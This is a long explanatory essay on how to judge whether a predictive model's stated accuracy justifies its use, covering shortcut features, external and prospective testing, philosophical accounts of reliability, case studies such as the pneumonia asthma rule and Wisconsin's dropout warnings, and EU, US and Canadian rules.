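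These results do not prove that life outcomes are unpredictable. As Freiesleben and Zezulka explain, that conclusion would require sufficiently varied models, enough data and measurements of all the relevant features. A supplier with richer records might do better, but one that claims to predict a teenager's future almost perfectly should be able to say what its data contain that 15 years of interviews did not. The same question applied to the governor of Salta's claim to name future teenage mothers five or six years ahead with "86%" certainty, even before anyone found the duplicated records.

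### What further evidence can exclude

Additional evidence helps to the extent that a model relying on features that do not generalise would probably have failed to produce it. The table ranks five kinds of evidence roughly by how much a good result can rule out, from least to most.

| Evidence | What a good result can exclude | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a simple baseline | That the model does no better than an obvious clue | It uses the clue and something else |
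| Results within subgroups | That the score depends on a recorded attribute | It relies on an attribute nobody recorded |
| Stress test | Reliance on the feature that the testers changed | It relies on a feature they did not think of |
| External test | Reliance on features that fail at the new site, including unnamed ones | It relies on a misleading feature that both places share |
| Prospective test in the place of use | Reliance on later information, or on features that fail in that setting | Conditions change afterwards |

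A baseline takes little work and can quickly show that a score is less impressive than it looks, as ranking patients only by hospital did for the pooled pneumonia model. Beating the baseline proves little, however, because the model may still be using the hospital along with other information. Scoring each hospital's patients separately is more informative, since recognising the hospital cannot then improve the score.

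D'Amour and colleagues treat subgroup results as one type of stress test. Another type changes all the test data, for example by blurring every picture. A third type, the contrastive test, changes one thing in an individual input and compares the model's answers before and after. Each test checks what D'Amour and colleagues call a contract, an explicit, testable statement of how the model should behave. For the water model, one contract might be that changing the station number but not the sensor readings must not change the prediction. A contrastive test can reveal a violation that an average would hide, because errors in opposite directions may cancel out.

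An external test usually counts for more than a stress test because testers don't have to identify the feature beforehand. The stress test counts for more when they already suspect a feature that the external site shares. For example, if every hospital uses portable machines for its sickest patients, testing a model at more hospitals will not reveal that it relies on signs of a portable machine, but comparing portable and ordinary X-rays of equally ill patients might.

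A prospective test runs the model in the conditions where people intend to use it, so it can expose faults such as an input that arrives too late. But even accurate predictions may not improve decisions. A randomised trial can test whether they do by giving the model to some staff and not others. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), such a trial can show that access to the model caused a difference in the people studied. Applying the result to other organisations, tasks or versions of the model requires further evidence.

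Several good results are weaker evidence than they seem if the tests share a weakness. In the illustrative calculation, passing a second, fully independent external test would cut the estimate from 7% to about 1%. But if both test sites got their images and labels from the same supplier, a model that exploited the supplier's habits would probably pass both tests, and the estimate would stay near 7%. Reynolds warns that shared data, or models descended from the same original, can make evidence look independent when it is not.

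### When a score justifies reliance

Philosophers disagree about what must connect a model to the world before its answers deserve trust. Emily Sullivan, a philosopher of science, thinks the problem is link uncertainty, her term for a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to what it is supposed to represent. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* compares neural networks whose inner workings are equally hard to follow but which differ in how much is known about that link.

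Sullivan considers the uncertainty low for a network that identifies melanoma from photographs of moles, at least for the mostly white patients in the training data, because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. She considers it higher for Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from medical records. Deep Patient did surprisingly badly at predicting diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test does little to predict who will develop the disease. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracked doctors' decisions to order tests.

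The uncertainty is highest for a network that two researchers trained to recognise sexual orientation from faces on dating websites. Given five photographs of each person, it reached an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. The researchers presented this as support for a theory that sexual orientation originates in exposure to hormones before birth. But some of its clues were grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with those hormones, so the high score was no evidence for the theory.

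Sullivan writes about whether a model helps people understand something, which is different from whether it predicts well. A network that relied on grooming could keep predicting accurately for as long as fashions lasted. Her account also does not settle whether to rely on a particular model. Knowing that melanoma affects the appearance of moles makes a sound model possible, but it does not show that a particular network looks at the mole. Another skin-cancer network relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn. Background science can lower the starting estimate in the calculation, but a buyer still needs tests of the model itself.

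Sullivan's critics reply that explaining something with a model, in a strong sense of "explaining", does require understanding how the model works. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without deriving it from an underlying mechanism. A user who only wants predictions then needs to know where the regularity will hold and for how long.

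Freiesleben and Grote addressed that question in 2023 with a definition of robustness. As Grote, Genin and Sullivan describe it in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, a model is robust if its performance stays reasonably stable when something else changes, such as the place where people use it. Anyone who calls a model robust has to say which changes they expect and how much loss of accuracy they can accept. The word "robust" therefore means little on its own. A utility can test a more specific claim, such as that a water model loses no more than five points of accuracy after heavy rain at any of the town's stations.

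It is hard to choose the range of changes to test. Google Flu Trends might have passed any test of ordinary winters and still missed a virus that spread in spring. Testing a very wide range would avoid that mistake, but hardly any model would pass. Grote and colleagues acknowledge that people often lack the causal knowledge to tell a useful relationship from a misleading one, so developers have to proceed partly by trial and error.

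Another approach, reliabilism, judges a belief by the process that produced it. On this view, a person may be justified in believing a thermometer without knowing how it works, if it is usually right. According to *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, people in general implicitly take this attitude to machine learning. Durán (2023) defends a version for computer models in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*. Supporters of this version look for formal checks and test results, stable performance under varied conditions, a record of successful use, and the judgement of relevant experts. None of these requires anyone to see inside the model, which is an advantage because methods for explaining a network's answers can be wrong.

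Grote and colleagues raise several objections. The first of these safeguards would need formal guarantees that theory does not yet provide for neural networks. A record of success and expert approval are meaningful only in a field that already has sound standards for using such models, and introducing a model often unsettles those standards. Scholars disagree, for example, about how far judges should rely on a computer's estimate of risk. The account may therefore assume what it is meant to establish. A record of success also covers only the conditions that have occurred so far, and the people who keep it may count the wrong things as successes. Epic, for example, counted sepsis warnings that came after the doctor had prescribed antibiotics.

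Some philosophers argue that even guaranteed accuracy is not enough for knowledge. In their view, a model must also respond to the right features and stay accurate in situations that could easily have arisen. Grote and colleagues mention a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It may have been right about a particular wolf, but it would have been wrong about the same wolf on grass. Others require reliability only across a limited range of similar circumstances. That standard is easier to meet, but a buyer and a supplier may disagree about which circumstances count as similar.

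Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt ideas to AI evaluation from educational testing, where a test is valid only for a particular interpretation or use. They propose stating the conclusion to be drawn from a score, listing the conditions under which it would follow, looking for evidence for and against each condition, and narrowing the conclusion to fit the evidence. A random, untouched and sufficiently large test set supports a conclusion about more data of the same kind. A conclusion about other data needs evidence that performance is stable across them, and a conclusion about the task in general also depends on whether the test represents the task. Deciding to use the model raises further questions about costs, fairness and effects on the wider system.

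Reynolds adds that sound evidence for each step does not guarantee the conclusion. A supplier may show that a language model does well on legal questions, and a law firm may show that its lawyers catch most errors in documents drafted by a different product. Even if both studies are right, they do not show that the supplier's model is safe with the firm's lawyers. To combine the studies, someone has to check that they concern the same system, kinds of cases, conditions, outcome and period. Some companies advertised their legal-research tools as free of hallucinations (false or invented statements) because of how the tools were built. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

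*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) objects that this approach gives little help with vague abilities such as "reasoning". It argues that before judging whether a score measures reasoning, researchers need a tested theory of how reasoning relates to other abilities and to performance on different tasks. Reynolds agrees that claims about such abilities need this support, but argues that it would still not show how a product will work in a particular office. The objection matters less for a narrow prediction, such as whether tomorrow's water will be unsafe, because the laboratory can measure the outcome directly.

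The most practical form of validity for that kind of model is what *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls predictive criterion validity, meaning that the score predicts performance in use. Researchers can test this only if someone measures performance in use, and evaluations often leave out the people who will use the system. The same paper cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers, of which 83% covered technical performance, 30% covered human-centred evaluation, and only 15% combined the two.

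Sullivan argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that a model needs to meet a higher standard of external validation when its errors could do more harm. A 7% chance that a model relies on the wrong features may be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs but not for deciding which patients to examine. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) also rejects any universal accuracy threshold, and it warns against averaging different kinds of evidence into one risk score, because a strong result could then hide a serious weakness. It recommends asking whether the same action would be justified under each credible explanation of the evidence.

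## Whether a stated score can justify use in public decisions

When an agency argues that a model is 95% accurate and should therefore help decide which families to investigate or which claims to refuse, it relies on premises it may never have stated. The table lists five of them.

| Premise | Effect of a non-generalising feature | What stays open even if accuracy holds in use |
|---|---|---|
| The developer measured the score correctly | None, since a shortcut can earn a correctly measured score | Nothing |
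| The score carries over to the place and time of use | Defeats the premise | How long the accuracy will last |
| The predicted label is what the decision needs | Little | Whether a correct prediction answers the agency's question |
| Acting on the predictions does better than present practice | Weakens the premise, because staff act on wrong predictions | Whether the action helps, and whether a simpler method would do as well |
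| People affected can obtain reasons and contest the result | Makes the reasons misleading or hard to state | Whether anybody gives reasons and corrects mistakes |

A prospective test that confirmed the 95% accuracy would show that the score was measured correctly and that, for a time, it holds for new cases. It would not show that the agency had predicted the right thing, that acting on the prediction helps, or that anyone could challenge the result.

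### Measurement and transfer

A score can be wrong even when the model relies on no shortcut, as with the duplicated records in Salta and the coding error in the West Midlands violence model. An outsider with the code and data can often find such mistakes. It is harder to show that a correctly measured score will hold when the model is used, especially for public bodies, because their own past decisions determine which outcomes they can observe.

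*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "population misalignment" for a mismatch between the people in the data and the people a model will be used to assess. For example, courts learn whether a defendant is re-arrested before trial only if a judge released that defendant. A held-out test on released defendants can be large and free of errors, yet give no direct information about the people judges detained.

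Even a very large dataset may not match the place where a tool is used. American courts use the Public Safety Assessment to estimate the risk of releasing people before trial, and its data cover 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. According to Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) in *Against Predictive Optimization*, violent reoffending in some places that use the tool is less than a tenth as common as in those data. The tool's risk thresholds are badly wrong in those places, so courts there detain too many people.

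A useful feature can also stop generalising when people react to the model. In the questionnaire for COMPAS, another tool for American courts, defendants say whether they agree that a hungry person has a right to steal. Honest answers might be predictive, but a defendant who knows the purpose of the question can easily give the safer answer. The developer acknowledges that some people may fake their answers.

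### When the label is not what the decision needs

Agencies often cannot observe what they care about, so developers predict a substitute. A model meant to identify people who will commit crimes usually predicts arrests, which also depend on whom the police watch. Coston and colleagues suggest asking officials what they would ask an oracle that could answer any question about the future, and then comparing that question with the label in the data. For a child-protection hotline, they might ask whether a child will come to harm in the next year, but the records may show only whether someone phoned again or a court removed the child from home.

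A substitute outcome can still be informative. Coston and colleagues cite a study of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model for deciding which families to investigate in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Children with higher scores for the risk of removal from home were also more likely to need hospital treatment for an injury. This is evidence that the tool detects some real danger, although its scores could still be too high for families who attract more official attention.

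A label can also be accurate and medically important but wrong for the decision. *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models* describes an American project in the mid-1990s to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Patients at low risk of dying would take antibiotics there, and the rest would go to hospital. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one of the project's two data sets, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still considered the networks too risky to use on patients.

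They were worried about a rule learned by a less accurate model that people could read. The rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This pattern was real in the records because doctors thought these patients were in so much danger that they usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. In a talk on the case, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

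Some invented figures show why testing would not have exposed the problem. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die when they get intensive care, 20% would die if treated at home, and 11% of all patients in the records died. A model that gives asthma patients a 5% risk matches the records, so it will score well on a held-out test. It will also score well at any other hospital that treats asthma patients as intensively. But if doctors send 1,000 asthma patients home because their predicted risk is below average, 200 will die instead of 50. The model predicted the risk of death with the care that similar patients had received, but the doctors needed to know the risk without hospital care.

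The researchers could have removed asthma from the networks' inputs, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually intensive care, and a network might then have recommended sending them home. The researchers could not see even the asthma rule in the networks. They inferred that the networks had learned it because simpler models had learned it from the same data.

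Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the project. The model learned the asthma pattern again, and also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower-risk, possibly for the same reason. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest (a hard-to-read combination of many decision trees), so readability did not reduce accuracy in this case. However, a readable model helps only if someone recognises that a pattern is suspicious, and few patterns are as obviously strange as the asthma one.

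Whether the asthma pattern is a mistake depends on what the model is used for. The AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes it as "not necessarily right or wrong". An insurer that wanted to estimate deaths under existing care could reasonably include the pattern.

### When accurate predictions lead to worse results

Using a model changes what happens to people, so it can change the data that officials later use to judge the model. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a hospital that wants to give fewer terminal cancer patients radiotherapy because of the side effects. The hospital predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate and treats only the patients with the best outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend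 to die sooner, so they no longer receive radiotherapy, even though it helps them most because their tumours respond better to it.

The table adds illustrative numbers to their example.

| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | The model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

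The model predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will do worse, and the hospital's use of the prediction makes them do worse still. Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUC rises. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that AUC will stay the same or rise under quite ordinary conditions, when a treatment never harms anyone and a hospital that used to treat everyone starts reserving it for patients with a good predicted outlook.

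A helpful model can look like a failure because treatment prevents the outcomes it predicted. Suppose a model labels 100 patients high-risk and 100 low-risk, and without treatment 40 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients would have a heart attack. The model's AUC is 0.70. If doctors treat the high-risk patients and only 15 of them have a heart attack, the AUC falls to 0.56. An agency that monitored only AUC might withdraw the model even though its use had prevented 25 heart attacks.

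Calibration, by contrast, measures whether predicted risks match actual rates. The radiotherapy model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% survived once the hospital used it. A calibration check would reveal that change, but not whether it was good. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is perfectly calibrated both before and after deployment must have made no difference, because either no patient's treatment changed or it changed only where the treatment had no effect.

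Van Amsterdam and colleagues' proofs cover a simple case, with one two-valued feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. Real treatment policies are more complicated, so a hospital cannot tell from the AUC alone whether its model helps. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is better but still unreliable, because other things change at the same time. They therefore recommend a randomised trial that compares the outcomes of patients whose doctors have the model with those of patients whose doctors do not.

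### Accurate dropout predictions in Wisconsin

In 2012 Wisconsin's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System, which uses more than 40 pieces of information to predict whether children in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied data on more than 200,000 students and found that the system ranked them well. About 97% of the students it rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it rated high-risk and roughly 90% across the state.

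To find out whether the ratings helped, the researchers compared students just above and just below the cutoff for the high-risk group. These students were almost alike except for their rating, so a difference in graduation rates would suggest that the rating had an effect. The best estimate is that a high-risk rating raised a student's chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the 95% interval runs from −2% to 12%, so the result is compatible with a useful benefit or with none. About two thirds of schools regularly logged in to the system, and the result was still uncertain when the researchers looked only at schools that actively used it.

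One possible explanation is that schools had too little guidance or money to help the students identified by the warnings. Earlier randomised trials of similar systems also found little benefit. In a federal trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, schools that got an early warning system had slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no improvement in suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. These trials were too short to measure graduation.

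Perdomo and colleagues also argue that Wisconsin did not need a score for each child. Graduation rates differ so much between school districts that the state could use facts about a child's school and district to identify students who need help about as well as it could with individual predictions. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Adding test scores and other personal data makes the predictions slightly more accurate but hardly improves the choice of whom to help. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions for whole schools or districts offer a more practical way to raise graduation rates.

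This conclusion assumes that the available help works about equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate. If tutoring, for example, helped only students with particular difficulties, individual information would matter more. Perdomo and colleagues also warn against applying the finding to places with different patterns of segregation, such as New York City. The finding still raises the question of whether the extra accuracy changes anyone's outcome, which cannot be determined from a model's test score.

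A rating can itself do harm. A former student told The Markup that listing children as high-risk labels them without giving them a chance. Nobody has measured how much such labels affect students in Wisconsin, but a school-level programme would avoid labelling individual children.

### Reasons and a way to contest

Even a very accurate model makes mistakes, and the people affected need a way to correct those mistakes. Wang and colleagues require that people can see the data about them, see enough about the model to understand the result, and have an accessible way to get a mistake reviewed and corrected. They found no satisfactory arrangement for this in any of the eight systems they examined. For example, incorrect criminal records have led to wrong COMPAS scores, but defendants cannot challenge the information that goes into their score.

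When a model relies on a shortcut, it is harder to give people reasons for its decisions. If a benefits model relies on which office handled a claim, the agency can name that feature, and the claimant can reply that it has nothing to do with her. The pneumonia network could recognise a hospital from most parts of an X-ray, and nobody could turn that into a reason a patient could dispute. A plausible explanation that mentioned only the lungs would be worse than none, because it would lead the patient to object to the wrong thing.

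Proper review takes staff time, which reduces the savings that often motivate an agency to buy a model. But the harm from inadequate review can outweigh those savings. In the Netherlands, the authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, and the prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned. Wang and colleagues treat this as a failure to let people contest automated decisions.

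### Who should have to prove what

Wang and colleagues conclude that people should presume a whole class of systems illegitimate. They call the class predictive optimization, meaning machine learning that predicts an individual's future in order to make a decision about that person. They chose eight important examples, including COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, and checked each against seven objections:

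- good predictions may not lead to good decisions
- the label may be a poor substitute for the real goal
- the data may not match the place of use
- people's futures are hard to predict
- error rates differ between groups
- people cannot contest the results
- people change their behaviour to get a better score

They found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case. They therefore argue that developers should have to answer all seven objections before deployment, rather than critics having to prove each new system harmful.

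The presumption can be rebutted. Wang and colleagues have little objection to a travel agency predicting who may want a holiday. They ask for more justification when a government makes the decision, when people cannot go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, and when the decision imposes a burden. They also accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harm.

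Their evidence does not establish that nearly all such systems fail. They picked the eight systems for importance and wide use, and "partial evidence" includes findings about similar systems and their own reasoning. But the case for putting the burden on the agency does not depend on a failure rate, because an agency that exercises power over people owes them a justification and usually has the data, contract and access needed to provide one.

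Coston and colleagues prefer to judge each system separately. They ask whether a model predicts what officials think it predicts, whether it fits the values of the people affected, and whether it stays reliable as conditions change. No model fits its use perfectly, if only because its data come from the past, so they ask how large the mismatch is. They criticise ordinary checklists for treating release as a given and checking only whether a team has completed every step before it. They also ask whether the agency should use a model at all, and they stress that good answers about validity would not be enough to justify using one.

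The two positions differ most when an agency lacks an answer. Wang and colleagues hold that the agency may not proceed. Coston and colleagues leave the decision to discussion among developers, managers, frontline staff and the public, possibly with an independent board. Their approach allows an agency to use a helpful system despite some remaining uncertainty, but it can also allow the agency to discuss a gap in the evidence and then ignore it.

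A third group of scholars asks what would happen without the model. In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai argue that human decision-making is a kind of algorithm too, with failings such as fatigue, prejudice and inconsistency. They conclude that officials should compare a model with the people it would assist or replace, rather than with a perfect decision-maker. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues made this comparison for bail decisions in New York City. In their simulations, a model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. They addressed the missing outcomes of detained defendants partly by comparing strict and lenient judges. The simulated results depend on the label and on judges following the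 model's ranking.

Kleinberg and colleagues had earlier argued that some policy problems need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, and carrying one will not change the weather. One of their examples was hip and knee replacement, which does little good for a patient who dies soon afterwards. Wang and colleagues reply that few real problems are like the umbrella decision. They quote an estimate that moving operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to healthier ones would avert 10,512 futile operations a year but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived. Other patients would get those operations, so judging whether the exchange is worthwhile requires knowing how much each patient would gain from surgery, which predictions of death do not measure.

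Wang and colleagues also argue that existing practice is not the only alternative to a model. An agency could use a simple published rule, hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, or change the service itself. For example, courts that want more defendants to attend hearings can send reminders, which reduced missed appearances in one study. An agency that compares a model only with its current staff might never consider such a change. Comparing the model with human decisions is still necessary, because a bad status quo also harms people, but the comparison should include these simpler options.

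### Human oversight as a safeguard

Agencies often respond to these objections by promising that a person will make the final decision. Two studies of Allegheny County's screening tool give this some support. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) examined a period when a technical fault caused the tool to show staff some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. Cheng and colleagues (2022) estimated that if the county had relied on the scores alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose families it investigated would have been 20 percentage points. With staff making the decisions, the gap was nine points.

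A promise of human review can also mean little. Toronto's health staff reviewed the beach forecasts but always followed them. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people tended to trust an algorithm's prediction over human judgement. A published accuracy of 90% or 95% may make a reviewer even less willing to disagree with the algorithm.

Human review is most useful when the reviewer has information that the model lacks. Allegheny's staff could use what a caller had told them as well as the county's records. A radiologist who has both the patient's history and the X-ray given to the model may notice when the model's answer makes no sense. A benefits officer who sees only a risk score has nothing to check it against. An agency that relies on human review should therefore count how often reviewers overrule the model and find out whether those decisions were better, because otherwise its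 claim that review improves accuracy is untested too.

### How the cost of error changes the evidence needed

All these disputes involve deciding how much evidence is enough. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false claim, or rejecting a true one, inductive risk. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

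Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists could report probabilities and leave others to decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this, and held that settling on a probability also means accepting a claim on limited evidence. In 2000, Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier steps in research, such as classifying ambiguous tissue samples in studies of whether dioxin causes cancer. Developers face similar choices when they label unclear cases or choose a threshold. The researchers on the 1990s pneumonia project weighted errors by their severity in their rule-learning program, because sending home a patient who needs hospital care is worse than admitting one who does not.

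A hypothetical model that detects false information in benefit claims is 95% accurate on an internal test, catching 95% of false claims and clearing 95% of honest ones. An agency has 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are false. The second column of figures shows the results if the model relied partly on a feature that stopped working, so that it now catches half the false claims and flags 10% of the honest ones.

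| | The score holds in use | The score falls in use |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 1,900 | 1,000 |
| Honest claims flagged | 4,900 | 9,800 |
| Share of flagged claims that are false | 28% | 9% |

Suppose the agency first wants to use the model to decide which claims its staff should inspect. If $p$ is the chance that a flagged claim is false, $B$ the benefit of acting on a false claim and $C$ the harm of acting on an honest one, acting is worthwhile when

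$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If finding a false claim does 20 times as much good as a needless inspection does harm, $p$ has to exceed only about 5%. The model meets this threshold even if its score falls. Inspecting 6,800 claims flagged by the weakened model would find about 630 false ones, compared with about 136 if the claims were chosen at random. If the agency currently chooses claims at random, it could reasonably start a limited trial on modest evidence. It should keep inspecting some unflagged claims at random, or it won't learn how many false claims the model misses. It should also check whether the needless inspections fall repeatedly on the same people, since they then do more harm than the formula assumes.

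Suppose the agency then proposes to stop payments to everyone the model flags and accuse them of fraud. If wrongly accusing an honest person does 20 times as much harm as correctly accusing a dishonest one does good, $p$ has to exceed about 95%. The model reaches only 28%, even if its score holds perfectly. To reach 95% while still catching 1,900 false claims, it could flag no more than 95 honest claimants, or about one in 1,000. To be 95% confident of an error rate that low, the agency would need to test the model on roughly 3,000 honest claims, representative of the claims it will receive, and get no false alarms.

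Even that would not justify accusing a particular person. A false claim can be an honest mistake, so the label does not establish fraud. The score is a reason to look at the claim. Any accusation should depend on what an investigator finds, and the claimant should have a chance to reply. Approval to use the score for ordering inspections therefore does not cover using it to make accusations.

### What the rules require

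Legal rules in the European Union, the United States and Canada require more than a stated score, but none of the three main instruments expressly requires every important model to pass an external or prospective test before use.

The EU's AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy from "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits, but it does not give a number. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it. Training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and must reflect the setting where people will use the system. Developers must test against measures and thresholds they set beforehand. They may test in real-world conditions but generally do not have to, and the data requirement does not specify that test cases come from a new place.

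These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

The US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies in April 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety, as the National Law Review explains. Agencies must test such systems before deployment in a way that simulates expected real-world outcomes, according to Winston & Strawn's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. They must assess each system's impact and monitor it afterwards. If an agency cannot properly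 reduce the risks, it must stop using the system.

This comes closer to measuring performance in use than a random held-out test does, but the old records used in a simulation could still contain the same shortcut as the training data. Agencies had 365 days to document compliance. They can also grant waivers, which they must report and disclose publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

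Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal agencies to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment since 2019. The assessment sorts systems into four impact levels, and the higher levels carry stricter duties, such as expert review and a final decision by a person. Agencies must test the data and the model for unintended bias before launch, monitor results afterwards, and tell people how to challenge a decision.

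| Instrument | Test before use | External test required? | Prospective test required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk duties from December 2027) | Against measures and thresholds set in advance | Not expressly | No, though developers may test in real-world conditions |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Simulates expected real-world outcomes | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| Canadian directive | Checks data and model for unintended bias | Not expressly | Not expressly |

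All three also require monitoring after launch, which can reveal some of what a prospective test would have shown, but only once the model is already affecting people. An agency that monitors only accuracy could also miss harm like that in the radiotherapy example, where the AUC rose as more patients died. An agency can use the contract to set a higher standard than the law does. For instance, it can require the supplier to run the finished model silently on new cases and report the errors before any official sees a score.
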